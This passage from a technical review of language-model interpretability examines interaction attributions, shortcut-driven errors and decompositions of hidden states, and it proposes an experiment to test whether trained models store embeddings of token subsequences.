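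where $\bar f$ is the average output. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit, and a formula that always predicts the average gets 0. In practice, Kang and colleagues estimate it from 10,000 random masks per input.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model runs by a factor of about ten by first fitting decision trees to the outputs. They found that about 200 coefficients fit as well as the full set extracted from the trees, both on film reviews of 256 to 512 words classified by DistilBERT, a small model, and on image-caption pairs scored by CLIP. Neither model generates text. In a separate analysis of 20 inputs from the same tasks, they ran SPEX until $R^2$ exceeded 0.9. They used that threshold as a stopping rule, but reaching it shows that a small collection of coefficients can fit well on these inputs.

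Kang and colleagues report that most of the sets had fewer than five members, but they designed their method for sets of up to about five, so it could miss larger ones. For generative models, the evidence comes from question answering with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. There too, formulas with interactions generally fitted better than formulas with a separate effect for each part. Butler and colleagues report an advantage of about 15% to 25% across their four datasets. So the Llama models' outputs depend on combinations of parts, at least when much of the input is missing.

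### Fourier coefficients are not subset interactions

A few interactions between tokens can produce 200 Fourier coefficients. Suppose two tokens add 3 to the output only when both are present, and nothing else affects it. This function has one nonzero subset interaction, of size 3, but its Fourier form has four coefficients of size 0.75, for the pair, each token and the empty set. In general, a joint effect of $k$ tokens produces $2^k$ coefficients of equal size. Three joint effects of six tokens each, with no tokens in common, would produce 190 coefficients.

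This affects another of Butler and colleagues' findings. They took the sets with the largest coefficients and removed one member at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. They conclude that important interactions usually come with important smaller ones. But an effect that requires all of its tokens gives 100% on this measure, even when the smaller sets do nothing alone. Converting the coefficients into subset interactions first would give a clearer answer, although subset interactions are more sensitive to noise.

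The fit is also measured mostly on inputs missing about half their words. A random mask keeps each word with a probability of one half, so nearly all masks of a 300-word review keep between 124 and 176 words. A high $R^2$ by itself is therefore weak evidence that the formula holds for the intact review. Butler and colleagues partly address this by taking the full input and removing the parts that their formula identifies as important. This changed the output over 20% more than removing the parts chosen by a formula without interactions.

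One of Kang and colleagues' examples resembles the triggers in Sun and colleagues' experiment. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so pulling the lever is unnecessary. The model got the question wrong 92.1% of the time. One of the strongest interactions pushing it towards the wrong answer combined both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". These words are typical of the original puzzle, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to it.

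But they measured this interaction within a single prompt, whereas Sun and colleagues measured triggers across prompts without separating joint effects from the sum of individual effects. A stronger test would be to find a set of words with a large interaction in one prompt, insert it into many others, and check whether the interaction stays about the same. If a subsequence has a fixed output score, the interaction should change only with how much attention the subsequence gets.

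### Shortcuts that override the prompt

Newer models also make errors of this kind. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which the phrase "50 metres" suggests, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

Researchers wrote 500 two-option questions in which a familiar association conflicts with a condition stated in the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 3.6% of them wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 36.4%.

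A second test had 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, plus one fact that ruled one out. Hu and colleagues also asked the models about these facts separately to see whether they knew them.

| Model and reasoning setting | Errors, only names given (%) | Errors, profiles given (%) | Share of name-only errors where the model knew both facts (%) |
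|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9 | 0.2 | 60.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2 | 0.0 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, off | 37.2 | 3.4 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, on | 10.6 | 0.0 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.5 | 0.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.1 | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8 | 0.0 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3 | 0.0 | 53.0 |

Many of the errors therefore occurred even though the model could state the relevant facts when asked directly. Some of those correct statements may have been lucky guesses, and Gemini's results need extra caution because Gemini helped write the questions. Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt removed nearly all the errors, so the models could compare the two people when the facts were in context.

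Hu and colleagues explain the errors by how often associations occur in training text. In the simplest version of their theory, the prompt triggers two competing associations but does not change their relative strength. If one is 50 times as common in training as the other, the model favors it by about 50 to 1 regardless of what else the prompt contains. The proof relies mainly on the assumption that the prompt does not change this ratio. They also show that the more common association still wins if the prompt can change the ratio by only a limited factor. For instance, a tenfold change in favor of the rarer one would leave the common one ahead by 5 to 1.

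Hu and colleagues' data don't fit a simple version of this explanation. All the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. With high reasoning, GPT-5.2's error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. They suggest that the errors depend on how strongly a scientist is associated with a particular award, institution or field, but they could not measure this because the training data are not public. They describe their evidence as behavioural rather than mechanistic.

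Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, studied the internals of models given graphs or tables written out as text. When the models answered falsely despite having enough information, their attention was concentrated on structural cues that acted as shortcuts. Their feed-forward representations also did not reflect the supplied facts, and the models relied on memorised information instead. The feed-forward failures accompanied false answers consistently, while the attention pattern varied more from task to task. Looking only at which tokens a model attends to would therefore not fully explain these errors.

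## Whether hidden states of trained models decompose this way

Sun and colleagues' theorem is about hidden states, but their trigger experiments compare prompts with outputs. A more direct test would be to fit subsequence embeddings to a trained model's activations and check how well they predict its activations on new prompts. No published study seems to have done this.

Researchers have fitted other kinds of sums, without a term for each subsequence, to hidden states. These fits show how much of the hidden states simpler terms can explain, and some of the studies include controls that a direct test could reuse.

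### Position, text and a remainder

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, ran trained models on samples of 6,400 sequences and split the hidden state at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = m + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + r_{c,t}$$

Here $m$ is the average of all the hidden states. The vector $\text{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ minus $m$, and $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over text $c$ minus $m$. The remainder $r_{c,t}$ is whatever is left, so the sum is exact for any vectors.

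In GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, the position vectors lay close to a subspace of about 9 to 13 dimensions. In BLOOM, this held even when the input was random tokens. The size of the position vectors varied much more between models. Song and Zhong divided their largest singular value by that of all the centred states, and on web text this ratio was 0.84 for GPT-2 but only 0.14 for Llama 2. The ratio compares only the strongest directions, so it isn't a share of variance. The position and text vectors were nearly orthogonal in GPT-2, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05, but less so in Llama 2, where the average was 0.19 on web text and 0.32 on Wikipedia articles. The low-dimensional structure sometimes collapsed in the last few layers.

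The formula has no term for the token itself. If "Dax" and "baker" swap places in a text, the first three parts stay about the same. Anything specific to one token, or to a combination of tokens, is mostly in the remainder, which Song and Zhong did not break down further.

### Words, grammatical classes and their combination

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured a combination directly, though it combines a word with its grammatical class and not with another token. They averaged the hidden states of words such as "walk" separately over their uses as nouns and as verbs. They then split each average $M$ for word $i$ in class $c$:

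$$M(i,c) = m + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

The last term is an interaction. Suppose one coordinate of the average is 2 for "walk" as a noun, 6 for "walk" as a verb, and 4 for "talk" in both classes. The overall mean is 4, both words average 4, and verbs average 5. Adding the separate effects of word and class to the mean gives 5 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 6, so the interaction is 1.

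They applied this to six Pythia and OPT-BabyLM models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The second column below is for words that occur as both subjects and objects. The shares refer to differences between the averages $M$ at the end of the network:

| Component | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 4–8% | 5–10% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

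The interaction was below 1% in the input embeddings and grew with depth. After Houghton and colleagues removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, a simple classifier could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90–94% accuracy.

Trained models have components that are specific to a combination, but these differ from the theorem's embeddings, which are nearly orthogonal to each other. Between 11% and 24% of the squared length of the noun–verb interaction lay in the space spanned by the word and class vectors, while random subspaces of the same size captured at most 2–6%.

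A nonlinear network can also produce a small interaction that its task doesn't require. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class effects simply added up. In networks with ReLU neurons, they still detected an interaction in 45% of runs at the widest hidden layer, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The interaction's median share was only about 0.6%, far below that in the language models.

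Across individual uses of words in the language models, the interaction accounted for only 2–8% of the variation. Another 56–72% was specific to the word's context. That part would include the effects of particular earlier tokens, but the method doesn't separate them.

### One vector for each input token

Another decomposition does assign contributions to the earlier tokens. It splits the final hidden state into one vector per input token, as described in *Clippers 2/7*, Ohio State University's announcement of a talk by Byung-Doh Oh. The split is exact if the activation function is piecewise linear, as ReLU is.

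To see why, run the model on one prompt and hold fixed its attention weights, its normalisation factors and the set of active ReLU neurons. Every step is then linear apart from constants, and the hidden state has the form

$$h_t = b + \sum_{j\le t} A_{tj}\,W_E x_j$$

where $W_E x_j$ is the embedding of the token at position $j$. The matrices $A_{tj}$ and the constant $b$ depend on the whole prompt. The formula therefore has no terms for pairs or longer subsequences even when the model computes them.

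For example, a neuron in the theorem that detects a pair outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q-1)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the strengths of the two parts. When both are 1, it outputs 1, and the decomposition credits each part with 1 and the constant with −1. Subtracting one part's contribution gives 0, which matches the neuron's output when that part is missing. Subtracting both gives −1, but the neuron would output 0 if both were missing. An exact sum over single tokens is therefore compatible with a model that uses subsequence embeddings.

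Oh used the decomposition to remove one token's contribution at a time and measure the change in the probability of the next word. In regressions, the most influential context words were mainly those that often occur with the predicted word, followed by those linked to it by a syntactic dependency or by reference to the same entity. This is consistent with stored associations between pairs of words playing a large role, but doesn't show whether the model also has vectors for longer combinations.

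### Subspaces that hold one value at a time

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) looked for parts of representation space that act like variables, rather than giving each token its own term. The identity of the previous token is a variable in this sense because it has only one value at a time.

Their method learns a rotation $R$ of the hidden states and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks, which are the subspaces. With $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ for the part of state $n$ in subspace $s$, and $n^*$ for that part's nearest neighbour among the other states, it minimises

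$$\frac1N \sum_s \sum_n \mathrm{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)},\, \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big)$$

Suppose a horizontal plane contains three possible directions, a vertical axis contains two, and every state is the sum of one vector from each group. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the states lie on three lines, so each has a close neighbour. Projected onto a vertical plane, which mixes the two groups, they are farther from their neighbours. The method starts with small subspaces and merges those that share too much information.

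To test the result on known circuits in GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn changed one piece of information in the input, such as the previous token, and copied one subspace at a time from the changed input. They scored how concentrated the effect was, from 0 if all subspaces contributed equally to nearly 1 if one subspace produced the whole effect. The average score was 0.71 for their method, 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for the best of five baselines. On two of the five tests, that baseline scored higher than their method before adjustment for the subspaces' size or variance (0.73 to 0.63, and 0.74 to 0.50).

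If the hidden state at "baker" stores "Dax" in a subspace for an earlier token and "baker" in a subspace for the current token, the two together identify the pair without a separate pair vector. Subsequence embeddings differ because the hidden state can contain embeddings for [baker], [a, baker] and [Dax, is, a, baker] all at once. The GPT-2 results therefore favour separate variables for the information that Huang and Hahn tested. However, their method is designed to find independent groups, and it could place pair vectors inside a subspace without identifying them as pair vectors.

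### What token identity predicts

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, asked how much of a model's processing follows from the identity of its tokens. For every head, they averaged the attention that token $s$ pays to token $t$ over a corpus. With this average $P_{st}$, the average hidden state $c_t$ of token $t$, and the head's map $v$ from a state to the vector it copies, the predicted average output at $s$ is

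$$\hat z_s = \sum_t P_{st}\, v(c_t)$$

Physicists call this a mean field, which replaces many individual influences with their average. Adler and colleagues started from the input embeddings and applied the formula layer by layer, along with the model's own feed-forward layers. They predicted the average states of the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up about two thirds of the text, and compared them with the real averages. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two after subtracting the overall mean, averaged over layers.

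| How tokens influence each other | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Co-occurrence counts from the corpus | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| No influence, each token on its own | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average attention assigned to the wrong tokens | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

Numerical instability in the first layer explains some of Qwen's low scores, including the 0.26. The predictions were clearly worse for two Llama models, where applying a feed-forward layer to an average state gave a poor estimate of the layer's average output.

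These scores are for averages over many texts, and averaging removes most of what distinguishes one text from another. In GPT-2, even a token processed on its own scores 0.80. The table is therefore strong evidence about a token's typical hidden state, but weak evidence about its state in any particular prompt.

For a single prompt, Adler and colleagues predict the head's output with a second formula. They take the average attention from $s$ to $t$ in texts that contain $t$, rescale these averages to sum to 1 over the prompt's tokens, and use the resulting weights $\hat A_t$ to combine the average copied vectors $\bar v_t$. Suppose the averages from "a" are 0.06 for "baker", 0.04 for "pilot" and 0.10 in total for the other tokens. The weights are then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Swapping the two jobs in the prompt about Dax and Wug doesn't change these weights, so the predicted output stays the same.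 Any information linking Dax to baking must be in the difference between the head's real output $z$ and this prediction.

That difference splits exactly into two terms, where $A_t$ is the real attention and $\bar v_{t,X}$ is the vector that token $t$ contributes in prompt $X$:

$$z - \hat z = \sum_t (A_t - \hat A_t)\,\bar v_{t,X} \;+\; \sum_t \hat A_t\,(\bar v_{t,X} - \bar v_t)$$

The first term is unusual attention, and the second is unusual content at the attended tokens. The theorem's construction would produce both, because its matching heads attend based on which subsequences are present and copy states that contain subsequence vectors. But an induction circuit would also produce both, so finding them doesn't favour either mechanism.

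To measure how much the difference matters, Adler and colleagues replaced the output of every head with the prediction for that prompt. In a separate test, they left the heads alone and shuffled the context. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, with 48 to 60 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | GPT-2, heads replaced | GPT-2, context shuffled | Gemma-2 2B, heads replaced | Gemma-2 2B, context shuffled |
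|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random tokens | 9.19 | 7.09 | 14.01 | 5.03 |
| Few-shot tasks | 9.90 | 5.86 | 18.02 | 6.33 |
| Ordinary text | 2.36 | 2.53 | 2.36 | 2.72 |
| Random tokens, no repetition | −0.82 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.21 |

A rise of 2.36 nats cuts the probability of the right token by a factor of about 10. Typical hidden states may be predictable from token identity, but the model's predictions depend heavily on information the average leaves out. Some of the rise may come from giving the later layers inputs unlike any in training. Shuffling worsens predictions, which suggests that order matters. This is expected if models use subsequences, but models also need order for induction and syntax.

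In Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, the loss fell by more than three nats in roughly the first 100 training steps, and replacing the heads still made almost no difference to it. The replacement began to raise the loss after about step 128, and its effect grew quickly as induction heads formed. Since the replacement ignores the order of the context, ordered combinations of earlier tokens can't have mattered much before then to predictions at the common tokens.

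The size of the deviation doesn't measure combinations of tokens. In GPT-2, the average deviation was the same (0.29) on ordinary text as on random tokens. Adler and colleagues also ranked GPT-2's heads by how far their average output for each token deviated from the prediction. Induction heads ranked near the top, but several previous-token heads ranked near the bottom, because their average output for a token just reflects which tokens usually come before it. A search for large deviations could therefore miss the heads that write the traces later heads combine.

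### Features from sparse autoencoders

The features of a sparse autoencoder come closest to the form of the theorem. If $d_i$ is the vector of feature $i$ in the learned collection, usually called a dictionary, each hidden state is approximately

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0$$

If some feature were active exactly when a certain subsequence is present, its vector would be a candidate for that subsequence's embedding.

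Some features respond to more than one token. The feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 for a line break after an "ee" sound, described earlier, depends on both the line break and an earlier word. But a feature can respond to a phrase without being specific to it. Saurez and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B's representations of country names with those of descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 91.5% of attention heads, country names were on average more similar to descriptions of the same country than to descriptions of other countries. They also report that sparse autoencoders, trained without labels, learn features that align with the directions of such names. The phrase about the Eiffel Tower therefore activates a direction it shares with the token "France", whereas in the theorem different subsequences have nearly orthogonal vectors.

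Sparse autoencoders can also learn a single feature for a pair of tokens that the model stores as two separate vectors. Suppose the state at "York" is the sum of a unit vector for "York" and an orthogonal unit vector for a trace of "New". A common training penalty is proportional to the sum of the feature strengths $z_i$. The strengths total 2 with a separate feature for each vector, but only 1.41 with one feature in the direction of the combined vector. If the two tokens usually occur together, training may therefore produce the pair feature. Ruling this out would require showing that the pair's vector contains something beyond the sum of the vectors for its parts.

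Because the coefficients aren't unique, two dictionaries trained on the same model could differ in which combinations have their own features. No study seems to have measured how often this happens for token combinations. A feature would be better evidence if separately trained dictionaries of different sizes all contained it. Even then, it would need checking against simpler methods, because Saurez and colleagues also cite a 2025 evaluation in which sparse autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting known properties.

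### A direct test

A direct test should fix the set of subsequences in advance. Otherwise, one could explain away any failure by saying that the model uses different subsequences. Olmo-7B would be a good model to test because its training text is public. The set could include phrases common in that text, such as "keep that in" (before "mind"), and the triggers that Sun and colleagues found.

Researchers would then write many prompts that contain these phrases with varying gaps and surroundings, along with matched prompts in which other words replace some of the tokens. On half of the prompts, they would fit a vector for each part of

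$$h_t \approx m + \text{pos}_t + e(x_t) + \sum_{v} b(v) + \sum_{u} \varphi(u)$$

where $e(x_t)$ represents the current token, $b(v)$ is the trace of an earlier token $v$, and the last sum covers the chosen subsequences of two or more tokens that end at $t$. The rival model would drop the last sum and get the same number of extra vectors for single tokens, for instance separate traces for different distances. The test is which model predicts the states better on the other half of the prompts. This version gives every subsequence that is present a strength of 1. If the strengths can vary, the rival needs the same freedom, because with enough vectors one can fit almost any state.

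Houghton and colleagues' method of removing noise would help here. They estimate the same vector from each half of the data and take the dot product of the two estimates. If the true vector has a squared length of 1 and the noise in each estimate adds 3, the squared length of a single estimate averages 4. The dot product averages 1 because the noise in the two halves is independent.

Another check is to refit everything after randomly reassigning which prompts contain which subsequence. If the subsequence vectors still predicted new hidden states equally well, the original fit would not be evidence for the decomposition. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) includes a similar control for its finding that linear probes could read belief states from the residual stream. A belief state is the set of probabilities of the hidden conditions that could have produced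 a sequence. The control paired each activation with a belief state from elsewhere in the data.

The test of word order needs subsequences of at least three tokens, because reversing a pair changes the token at which it ends. "That keep in" has the same last token as "keep that in" and still contains the pairs [keep, in] and [that, in]. Only the vector for all three tokens in order should disappear. As "that keep in" is also ungrammatical, the comparison should cover many phrases, including some that make sense in both orders. (For some four-token phrases, the construction in the April 2025 preprint would itself fail this check, since it can accept parts in the wrong order.)

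The remaining step is to subtract one subsequence's vector from the hidden state and let the model continue, because a small interaction could be a by-product of nonlinear neurons and have no effect on the output. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the pair [keep, in] added 2.70 to the logit of "mind". Removing the pair's vector should lower that logit from 3.30 to 0.60 and leave the logit of "the" at 2.40. Removing a random vector of the same length should not do this, and adding the pair's vector to a prompt without the pair should make "mind" more likely. Later layers could rebuild the vector by attending to "keep" again, so researchers would have to remove it from those layers too.

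Phrases with invented names would provide a further control, because the model can't have stored embeddings for them during training. If these phrases showed an interaction of the same size, it would more likely come from a general mechanism, such as binding IDs, than from embeddings of particular subsequences.
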